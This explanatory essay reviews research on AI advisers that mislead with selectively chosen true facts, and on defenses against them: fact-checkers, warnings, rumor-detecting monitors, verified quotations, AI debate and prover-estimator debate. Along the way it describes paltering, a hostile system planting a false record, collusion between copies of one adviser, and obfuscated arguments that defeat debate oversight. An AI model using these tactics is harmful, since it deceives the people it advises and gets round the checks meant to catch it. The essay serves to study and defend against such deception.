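In 14.8% of the Study 3 conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't argue for the theory. It often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Across all the promoting conversations, belief rose by an average of 4.55 points, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85.2% (0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5). Costello and colleagues report that the conversations that did promote the theory produced 64% of the standard model's effect, which fits this estimate.

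Of the total drop of about 7.4 points, roughly 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from the model changing sides. This split is inexact because the model probably changed sides on the theories that were hardest to support with facts. If so, the theories it kept promoting were easier cases, and the 64% is too high for a typical theory.

The split matters because a checker could remove a hostile adviser's false claims but couldn't make the adviser change sides. For an adviser determined to mislead, the 7.8-point rise is therefore a better guide than the 4.55. Costello and colleagues also compared promoting with opposing in conversations where the model was willing to promote the theory. Promoting was still about 3 points weaker than opposing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 6.12 points, so the remaining advantage for the truth could be very small.

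Most of the checked claims in the promoting conversations were accurate even when the model had permission to lie. In Study 2, the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about the same as the overall average for promoting conversations. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the accurate conversations may have been about theories with more facts in their favor. Still, the result suggests that the model's persuasiveness didn't depend on its lies.

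True statements can make a false theory seem plausible, such as the theory that the moon landing was faked. NASA probably erased its original recordings of the Apollo 11 broadcast, the flag moved while the astronauts were planting it, and nobody has landed on the moon since 1972. A fact checker would accept all three statements. Someone who heard only these might doubt the landing, though good copies of the broadcast survive and observatories still bounce lasers off reflectors the astronauts left there. Costello and colleagues think their truth-constrained model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

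### How close this comes to a real checker

The constraint in Study 3 was only an instruction to the model, and nothing enforced it. An automated fact check rated 5.9% of the claims the model made in support of the theories as false. Each conversation contained about 12 claims that were relevant and concrete enough to check, so if the false ones were scattered at random, about half of the conversations would have included at least one. A real checker would have removed these claims, which might have made the 4.55-point effect smaller.

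A checker would also have removed many statements that weren't false. The conversations averaged about 35 claims, and roughly two thirds of them were too vague to check, were commentary or had little to do with the theory. The model was free to speculate and express opinions. An adviser restricted to verifiable claims would have lost most of this material, so its effect might be well below 7.8 points. The experiment didn't measure this, because no participant talked to an adviser whose every sentence had passed a check.

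The comparison between Study 2 and Study 3 is also less reliable than the comparison within each study. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and participants averaged 59 years old in Study 2 and 48 in Study 3. Age probably didn't matter much, since they found no reliable link between age and how far participants moved. They didn't preregister Study 3, and they describe all its results as exploratory. The difference between 4.55 and 10.98 is more reliable because they randomly assigned which side each Study 3 participant heard.

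Study 4 tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence for the theory. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. Developers can evidently build a strong preference for the truth into a model. But this protects only people who use such a developer's model, and the restriction to verifiable claims is meant for people who can't be sure that they do.

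Participants in the same study wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion willing to post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after talking to a model that argued against it. Models that promoted the theory raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. That caution wouldn't help the client with retirement savings, who can put $100,000 into a fund without telling anyone.

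### Whether lies make an adviser more persuasive

Among the three newer models that promoted the theories, Claude shifted people's beliefs the most and made the smallest share of false claims. The fact check rated 40.7% of its claims false, compared with 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's. The models differ in many other ways, so this proves little by itself, but a much larger study of political opinions points in the same direction.

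In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. They compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They tried eight prompts based on different theories of persuasion, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most effective prompt told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.60 percentage points on average, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

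To test whether false claims make a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, and its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, though the drop in persuasion could be due to chance (p = 0.157).

This test was weaker than it sounds, because the model hardly followed the instruction. In a conversation with 20 claims, a rise of 2.51 percentage points is only about half an extra false claim, which would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to have a detectable effect. Comparing all the models and prompts gives better evidence. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that a larger number of inaccurate claims was associated with greater persuasion.

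The more persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors are more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes will probably get a larger share of them wrong than one that produces five.

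If they are right, removing the errors would leave most of the persuasive effect in place. The most persuasive combinations of model and prompt moved opinions by 15.9 points and made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. A perfect checker would remove about 6.6 of these claims and leave 15.5, nearly three times the study's average of 5.6. At 0.30 points per claim, this would reduce the 15.9-point effect by about 2 points. The estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts, not from deleting claims.

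The truth instruction had a larger effect on conspiracy theories, probably because accurate evidence for them is scarce. On political questions such as housing or taxes, both sides can usually find plenty of facts to support their views. Financial advice is more like politics. The fund's adviser didn't need to invent anything because it could mention an 8.2% return, regular distributions and 140 securities.

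A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Showing readers a fixed page of verified claims instead of a chatbot might therefore weaken a manipulative adviser, but readers couldn't ask questions. Giving the model personal information about the reader increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Current models seem to gain little from tailoring their facts to each reader, but an adviser that knew its reader far better might gain more.

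### Warning readers that an AI may select its facts

Another defense is to warn the reader instead of restricting what the adviser says. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had participants talk to a model that was trying to change their political views. Some participants first saw a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way". Other participants saw no warning.

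The two experiments had 3,208 participants. In one, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Combining the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this didn't reduce the change significantly more than the general warning did.

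That is a large effect for a few sentences of text, but "about half" may be less certain than the interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced attitude change by 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change in the groups without a warning. The two calculations don't contradict each other, because they weight the topics differently. The paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

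The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI, which fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against persuasion. However, the experiments used models only to persuade, so they couldn't test whether the warning also makes people discount honest advice. Suppose a client should raise their estimate of a fund's risk by 20 points after hearing honest advice. If the warning halves every change, the client will raise it by only 10. The suspicious readers in the economists' models avoid some of this loss by working out what the adviser's silence means, which requires more than being harder to convince.

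Orchinik and Rand tested political attitudes and warn that the results may differ for factual beliefs. People usually know that political issues have another side, so a reminder may be enough to make them think of it. But someone hearing about an unfamiliar fund may not know what kind of unfavorable facts to consider.

Experience with an adviser could in principle teach people how suspicious to be. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were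 38% for the model that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong.

These models could argue for false answers, which a checker would often catch. Readers would probably find it harder to learn from paltering, because every statement would prove true if they looked it up later. Participants in Costello's Study 1 also rated the model that promoted theories about as unbiased as the one that opposed them.

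### AI readers given only truthful posts

People increasingly rely on AI systems to summarize news and social media. These systems might seem harder than people to fool with true statements, because they have no social reputation to protect and can check facts quickly. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumors that had circulated on Twitter during six news events.

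For each rumor, an AI system selected and arranged material from real reports into posts meant to make the rumor seem plausible without stating it as fact. Each post was then checked against the original reports. Fourteen AI models read the posts and described what they thought had happened. Only after that, the researchers told them the rumor and asked whether the posts supported it. Each model did this five times per rumor.

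Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumors more than 65% of the time. One rumor concerned Ahmed Merabet, a police officer killed in the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed him at the scene near the start and later reported his death. An AI reader concluded with 92% confidence that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. Another AI reader, given posts about a siege at a Sydney café, saw a count of 13 people alongside reports about hostages and concluded that there were 13 hostages.

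Some of the rumors were unverified rather than false, so a reader that accepted one could be right about the event but still wrong to treat a guess as something the posts had established. In a separate test with 158 of the rumors, three small models called between 6% and 20% of them true from general knowledge alone, and between 57% and 89% true after reading the posts.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku accepted 91.5% of the rumors, while the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 42.4%, the lowest share of any model. Newer models may therefore be more careful, and the experiment included none of the strongest systems of late 2026. Asking for more reasoning didn't help in the one comparison Hu and colleagues made. When they told two small models to think step by step about the Charlie Hebdo rumors, acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other. A model that has already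 guessed at a connection may use the extra steps to justify it.

### Voting and review

Taking a vote among several AI readers did not stop most rumors from being accepted. Hu and colleagues counted a rumor as accepted only if at least three of five readers accepted it, and the acceptance rate was still between 59.6% and 75.0% across the groups of models. They also gave another AI model the posts and all five readers' reports and asked it to judge, and it accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumors.

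Majority voting reduces errors when each reader is more likely to be right than wrong. If five independent readers each have a 30% chance of making a mistake, the majority will make it about 16% of the time, but that rises to about 84% if each has a 70% chance. AI readers aren't independent, since they all read the same posts and tend to fill the same gaps in the same way. Someone who hears that five systems agree may think there are five pieces of evidence, even though all five systems relied on the same posts.

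Hu and colleagues also looked for the most influential posts. With six small models, they found the post that had the strongest effect when read alone and removed it from the full set. This changed a verdict of "true" in 15.5% of the misleading sets, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But adding the same posts to ordinary news reports didn't consistently make the models more likely to judge the rumor true, so the posts' influence depended on what surrounded them.

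Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they knew exactly which conclusions followed from the evidence. Posts that properly established a conclusion produced much the same pattern of influence as posts that only suggested one. A filter that removed the most influential posts would therefore remove some of the most useful advice, because good evidence is supposed to change a reader's mind.

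### A monitor that looks for missing support

As an alternative, Hu and colleagues propose a monitor that checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A language model classifies each post as establishing the claim, only suggesting it, counting against it or being irrelevant. The monitor then subtracts the number of posts that count against the claim from the number that establish or suggest it, divides the result by half the total number of posts, and limits the score to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no single post establishes the claim.

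Suppose the claim is that an airport has closed. Four of six true posts describe delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers, and the other two are irrelevant. The score is 4 ÷ 3, which the monitor caps at 1, and no post establishes the closure, so the alarm goes off. If an accurate official notice of the closure replaces one of the irrelevant posts, the alarm does not go off.

Hu and colleagues tested the monitor with four small open models on 158 rumors and 80 true claims. After an alarm, the AI reader saw a warning that the posts were consistent with the claim but didn't establish it. Readers in the monitored condition could also answer "uncertain". They made correct decisions 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points more often than without the monitor. To reduce how much the models could rely on what they already knew, the researchers also replaced the names of people and places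 with fictional ones and generated new posts. In that test, the gains were 5.6 to 13.7 points.

These gains include the effect of letting readers answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for any rumor. A reader that never accepted anything would have scored 66.4%, by being right about all 158 rumors and wrong about all 80 true claims. With fictional names, the monitored readers scored between 68.3% and 76.8%, so their lowest score was only about 2 points better than refusing everything.

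The monitor also has trouble recognizing good support. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading sets of posts and only 4.4% of ordinary ones, but the ordinary posts mostly weren't about the rumor. When the same procedure arranged posts around true claims, the monitor found a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of cases. Readers would therefore have received many warnings about true claims. Strict checks on individual claims cause the same loss of coverage.

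One reason is that the monitor requires a single post to establish the whole claim. If one post proves that a ≤ b and another that b ≤ c, the monitor would count a ≤ c as unsupported because neither post establishes it alone. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to link each premise to its source and check the steps between them.

### Checking each claim and checking the inference

Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion the claims are meant to support, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related. A fact checker can confirm, for example, that Merabet was at the scene and that he died, but leaves the reader to decide whether he was the first victim. Corrections have the same limitation. In Study 2, a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the earlier false claims lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly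 below its starting level. If an adviser made no false claims, there would be none to rebut, and someone would have to explain what it had left out instead.

A proof assistant checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, as did the solver that tested answers against a parental leave policy. If the posts were written in a formal language, such a solver would not confirm that Merabet was the first victim, because the posts don't rule out an earlier victim.

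Few conclusions in ordinary advice follow logically from the evidence. Fourteen successes in 20 trials are good evidence that a drug works, but they don't prove it, so a solver that requires proof would reject a sensible recommendation. A more useful checker would have to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. For most subjects, that judgment would come from a person or another AI model, and the reader would have to trust it.

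Checking the inference also doesn't help if the evidence is incomplete, as it was for the doctor who saw only five successes from 20 trials. Hu and colleagues' monitor checks only the posts it receives, so it could approve a conclusion that a missing report would overturn.

Finally, the checker must be given the reader's conclusion. Hu and colleagues gave their monitor the rumor to test, but an adviser that palters can leave its conclusion unstated. The client could instead write down what they concluded from the conversation, such as "this fund is unlikely to lose much of my money in a year." The adviser's three facts don't establish that, so the check should fail, giving the client a reason to ask about past losses before investing.

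## Verified quotations from one adviser and from two opposed advisers

A second adviser, hired to argue against the fund, would bring up the 18% fall unprompted, so the client wouldn't have to guess what the first adviser had left out. Researchers have tested this remedy for selective evidence with advisers who could quote from a text the reader couldn't see, while software confirmed that each quotation was exact. Readers usually chose the right answer more often with two opposed advisers than with one. But this only works if someone finds the right evidence and the reader has time to follow the dispute.

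### An exact quotation for every answer

GopherCite, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, was an early system that gave a quotation with each answer (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The system sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the model text from the results. The model wrote a short answer, then the title of a page, then a quotation from it. As the model wrote the quotation, software allowed only words that matched the page, so the model couldn't misquote it.

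Software could confirm that a quotation was exact, but people had to judge whether it supported the answer. Raters accepted a response if the answer was a reasonable reply and the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They accepted 80% of responses to 115 factual questions, compared with 83.5% when people had chosen the answers and passages. They accepted 67% of responses to 121 questions that called for an explanation.

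The system could also say "I don't know" when a second model gave its answer a low score. When it attempted only 70% of the factual questions, raters accepted about 90% of its responses. Out of 100 questions, it would then give about 63 supported answers and 7 unsupported ones, instead of the 80 and 20 it would give if it answered them all. A reader who can't tell supported answers from unsupported ones may well prefer this, despite getting 17 fewer supported answers.

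The model wrote its answer first and then chose a quotation to support it. Neither the raters nor the second model, which Menick and colleagues trained to predict the raters' preferences, saw any of the page beyond the quotation. Suppose a page says, "The drug did not raise blood pressure in patients under 40." A model could quote only "The drug did not raise blood pressure" and pass the software's check. Training could reward this, because the shorter quotation looks like better support for a claim that the drug is safe.

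### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers. Raters found 59.3% of the responses reasonable and supported, but only 22.2% of the answers were both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model produced the answer "wings" and a quotation from a page that mentioned the company's slogan. It also produced the claim that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, which is true in the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

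Few readers would believe either answer. The more serious problem is that hardly anyone has written a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that must support its answer with a quotation can repeat the slogan but can't give the true answer. Menick and colleagues give another example of a true claim that the restriction excludes. "No US President was ever an AI researcher" follows from the presidents' biographies, but no short quotation establishes it.

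They also warn about selected evidence. A model could quote a study without mentioning that several others had failed to reproduce its results. Menick and colleagues suggest adding an opponent that looks for evidence against each claim and could quote the failed replications. An opponent would also help with the claim that no president was an AI researcher. If it has a strong incentive to find a counterexample and finds none, the reader has some grounds for believing the claim.

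Later systems have not made citations reliable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a finding by Magesh and colleagues (2025) that specialized legal AI tools gave made-up information in 17–34% of queries, even though the tools retrieved documents before answering. This shows that access to the right documents doesn't keep false statements out of an answer, though the range doesn't directly measure how often a citation fails to support its claim. They also cite a 2024 finding that GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references in a medical task. A simple lookup would catch an invented reference, but a person or another model would have to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the claim.

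### One adviser compared with two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested selection more directly. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story without being able to read it. The advisers could read the whole story, and the stories averaged about 28,000 characters. The advisers could write what they liked and quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the quotations were exact.

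Some judges talked to one adviser, whom the researchers had assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer with equal probability. Others heard two advisers argue for opposite answers. A single adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn as each of the two opposed advisers, so both groups of judges could receive the same amount of material. The advisers were humans in some sessions, mostly members of New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 in others.

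*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which all the advisers were AI models. To make the advisers more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most convincing. Their main test with people had 21 judges and 47 questions. They also measured how well judges did without an adviser.

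| Judges and advisers | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (2023) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (2023) | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models judging GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the stories answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, so the human judges in the 2024 experiment did almost as well without reading them. An AI judge with the full text reached 92.5%. For AI judges without the text, hearing two advisers closed about 60% of the gap between that score and their score with no help, while hearing one closed about 13%.

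The result for GPT-4 in 2023 is the exception, probably because GPT-4 was bad at the task. It supplied less than half as much new quoted material per round as the human advisers, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. When GPT-4 argued alone, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than if it argued for the right one (74%). When human advisers argued alone for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

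This suggests that a lone adviser becomes more dangerous as it gets better at arguing, and Khan and colleagues found that pattern when they varied the advisers' skill. AI judges became less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as opposed advisers did, because skill helped the adviser with the right answer more than its opponent. The result for opposed advisers is encouraging, since people want this defense for advisers far more persuasive than themselves. But the strongest adviser in the experiment was GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than the systems of late 2026, and the trend may not continue.

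### Why judges did worse with one adviser

In the 2023 experiment, a lone human adviser revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while two opposed advisers together revealed 3.5%. Judges did better with two opposed advisers despite seeing less verified text, apparently because an opponent chose part of it.

Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions that ended in a wrong judgment and found that, in 52% of those with a lone human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of the wrong judgments with a lone AI adviser. The judges could ask for contrary evidence, but if the adviser gave none, they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the adviser was hiding it, which is the same uncertainty a silent seller relies on.

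To test how much the advisers' own arguments contributed to errors, Khan and colleagues also gave an AI judge quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. With either one or two advisers, the judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. This is unusually direct support for restricting advisers to verifiable claims, because the unverifiable part of the advice mostly helped advisers who were wrong. Human judges might react differently, and some questions need an argument to connect the quotations. Khan and colleagues kept both in their main experiment because people find the combination more natural to read.

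Quotations still need to be checked when an adviser has an opponent. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, the adviser with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right. The judge would then hear two confident accounts and have no way to choose between them.

The judges in these experiments had no prior opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and judges skeptical of those views assessed factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and the benefit was larger for judges with mainstream views. When those judges started out wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% after hearing one adviser and by 9.9% after a debate.

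### Competition in place of suspicion

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, gives a theoretical reason to expect these results. A reader facing one adviser who can withhold facts but can't misstate them has to be suspicious and well informed to avoid being misled. If several such advisers have sufficiently opposed interests, the reader may not need to be either.

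Suppose a trusting reader is about to make a decision that they would reject if they had all the evidence. If an adviser has the missing evidence and prefers the decision the reader would make with full information, that adviser gains by showing the evidence, and the reader changes course.

In the earlier example of a doctor considering a drug with 20 trials, suppose 14 trials succeeded. The adviser arguing for the drug proves that at least 14 succeeded, and the adviser arguing against it proves that at least 6 failed. Since 14 + 6 = 20, the doctor has the complete record without a separate proof that nothing is missing. As before, this raises the doctor's confidence from 50% to 84%.

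The method fails if each adviser can show only five trials. The doctor then sees five successes and five failures whether 14 trials succeeded or only 10 did. A doctor who took these ten results at face value would be 29% confident in both cases, although the full records support opposite conclusions. Asking each side for a verified count instead of examples would fix this.

Competition between advisers doesn't always work, and Milgrom and Roberts did not claim that it does. Two advisers selling rival funds will each tell the client about the other fund's losses, but neither gains by mentioning that a savings account would suit the client better. In the experiments with stories, one of the two answers was always right and an adviser always defended it. A reader who sets up a debate on a new question can't ensure that the right answer is one of the options without already knowing it. A third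 adviser who argues that both options are bad would help, if someone thinks to add one.

The advisers might also cooperate, as Christiano's genies might have, especially if they are two copies of the same AI system. Developers can train the copies on a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, but this keeps them opposed only if winning the game is actually their goal.

### When the right side loses

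Human judges in the 2024 experiment chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues sorted these mistakes by cause, and some had more than one. In 67% of the mistakes, the adviser with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence in it.

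Better advisers should make the first kind of mistake less often. But they can't help much when no quotation establishes the relevant fact, or when neither side has the evidence. For example, an opponent who searches every journal won't find failed trials that a company never published.

Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the mistaken judgments about human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. AI judges, however, were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones became clearly less accurate after that. Letting human judges ask questions during a debate didn't make them more accurate.

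One response is to act only on confident judgments. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgments made with less than 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 94%, but only 65% of the questions remained. Another response is to pool several people's judgments on the same debate. Pooling up to six raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, but took up to six times as much human time.

### Disputes too long to check

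A judge can easily read all of a 900-word debate about a short story, but an argument about a reactor design might run to thousands of pages. In the original proposal for AI debate, the judge doesn't have to read it all, because one adviser breaks a claim into parts, the opponent picks a part to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach something a person can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large program. The opponent claims that one function gives a wrong result. The first adviser traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that relies on a shared library. The first adviser cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

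This procedure has a known weakness, which also appeared in earlier experiments. Suppose an adviser falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Both advisers know from a fast test that the number has factors, but the test doesn't find them. The adviser divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. The adviser then divides whichever range the opponent disputes, and this repeats until a single candidate is left. The judge checks that candidate, which almost certainly isn't a factor, and sides with the adviser who lied.

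We can check whether a number is prime without a debate, but a flaw in a long argument about a reactor could be hard to find for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this kind of argument obfuscated. They propose that the opponent estimate probabilities instead of choosing which claim to dispute. For simplicity, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The opponent says so, and says that each range is equally likely to contain it. On these estimates, each claim of "no factor here" has a 90% chance of being true, but the ten claims cannot all be true.

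The adviser must now pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. But the adviser doesn't know where the factor is either. Whichever range it picks, the claim will be true about 90% of the time, as the opponent predicted. The adviser therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, averaged over many questions, an opponent can withstand such tactics with effort comparable to the adviser's.

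This puts honest advisers at a disadvantage, because an opponent can also cast doubt on true claims. Suppose 200 of 300 studies favor a drug, and an adviser says that most studies do. To make that claim certainly false, the opponent would have to overturn 50 studies, which means giving each of the 200 a 25% chance of being wrong. Now suppose an honest adviser's argument has 100 necessary steps. The opponent can say that exactly one step is wrong and that nobody knows which, so the whole argument fails even though each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

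The protocol can't distinguish this honest argument from the false one about the prime number, so it rejects both. It works for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence but rejects those that depend on a long chain of steps. Mathematical proofs are usually long chains, but a proof assistant can check every step. This limitation matters most for long arguments in law, engineering or medicine, where no such checker exists.

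The result is still theoretical. An early version of the main theorem defined a stable argument incorrectly. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the revised paper dates from July 2026. The theorem assumes that the final human judgment is correct. It also allows the opponent's work to grow steeply with the number of parts an argument is divided into at each stage. The formula includes a factor of 128 for two parts and about 10.7 billion for ten, so in practice advisers would have to use very few parts at a time. Because the guarantee holds on average, it is more useful for training honest advisers than for certifying a particular answer.

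### Who has time to audit

All these methods rely on a person at some point. Khan and colleagues' judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or over nine minutes each. Someone who asked an AI adviser 20 questions a day would need about three hours a day to judge the answers with the same care. Few people would do this. An adviser that can predict which quotations its readers never open can use those quotations carelessly or deceptively.

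Liu and colleagues propose that people share the work. After a person and an AI system solve a problem together, the system would record what they learned in a structured form called a Knowledge Object. It contains a claim, the evidence for it, where it applies, its known limitations, and who has checked it. In their example, the claim is that a common way of managing database connections causes errors above 100 requests a second. The evidence is 12 incident reports and some load tests. Alice, a senior engineer, confirms the claim for one type of web service. Bob later finds a case where it doesn't hold and adds that to the record.

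Liu and colleagues expect critics to object that human checking will slow everything down, and they reply that one engineer's check can serve 99 later developers. If the engineer spent an hour on the record, and each of the 100 developers would otherwise have spent 20 minutes, the team would save about 32 hours. They also suggest different levels of scrutiny for different claims, as on Wikipedia, where only 0.1% of articles go through the review for "featured" status. Everything else could be labeled as unvalidated.

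This is a sensible way to handle checks that many people need. It helps less with personal advice, because few people share a client's age, savings and plans. A mistake by Alice would also reach all 99 developers, who might be less careful because her name was on the record. Under the proposal, a check can be as light as confirming a suggestion, and people who confirm suggestions all day tend to stop reading them. Liu and colleagues argue for the proposal but haven't tested whether such records reduce errors.

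Selection would still be possible, because the AI system would propose which lessons to record and later choose which records to show Bob. If it wrote 10,000 records and Alice had time for only 60, it might also influence which 60 she saw. An opposed adviser could search for records to challenge and send Alice only the disputed ones, much as a debate leads the judge to one version number.

Alice could also pick her 60 records at random, so that the system can't influence the choice. If 5% of the records were wrong, she would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if a hostile system had planted a single false record among the 10,000, her chance of finding it would be 0.6%.
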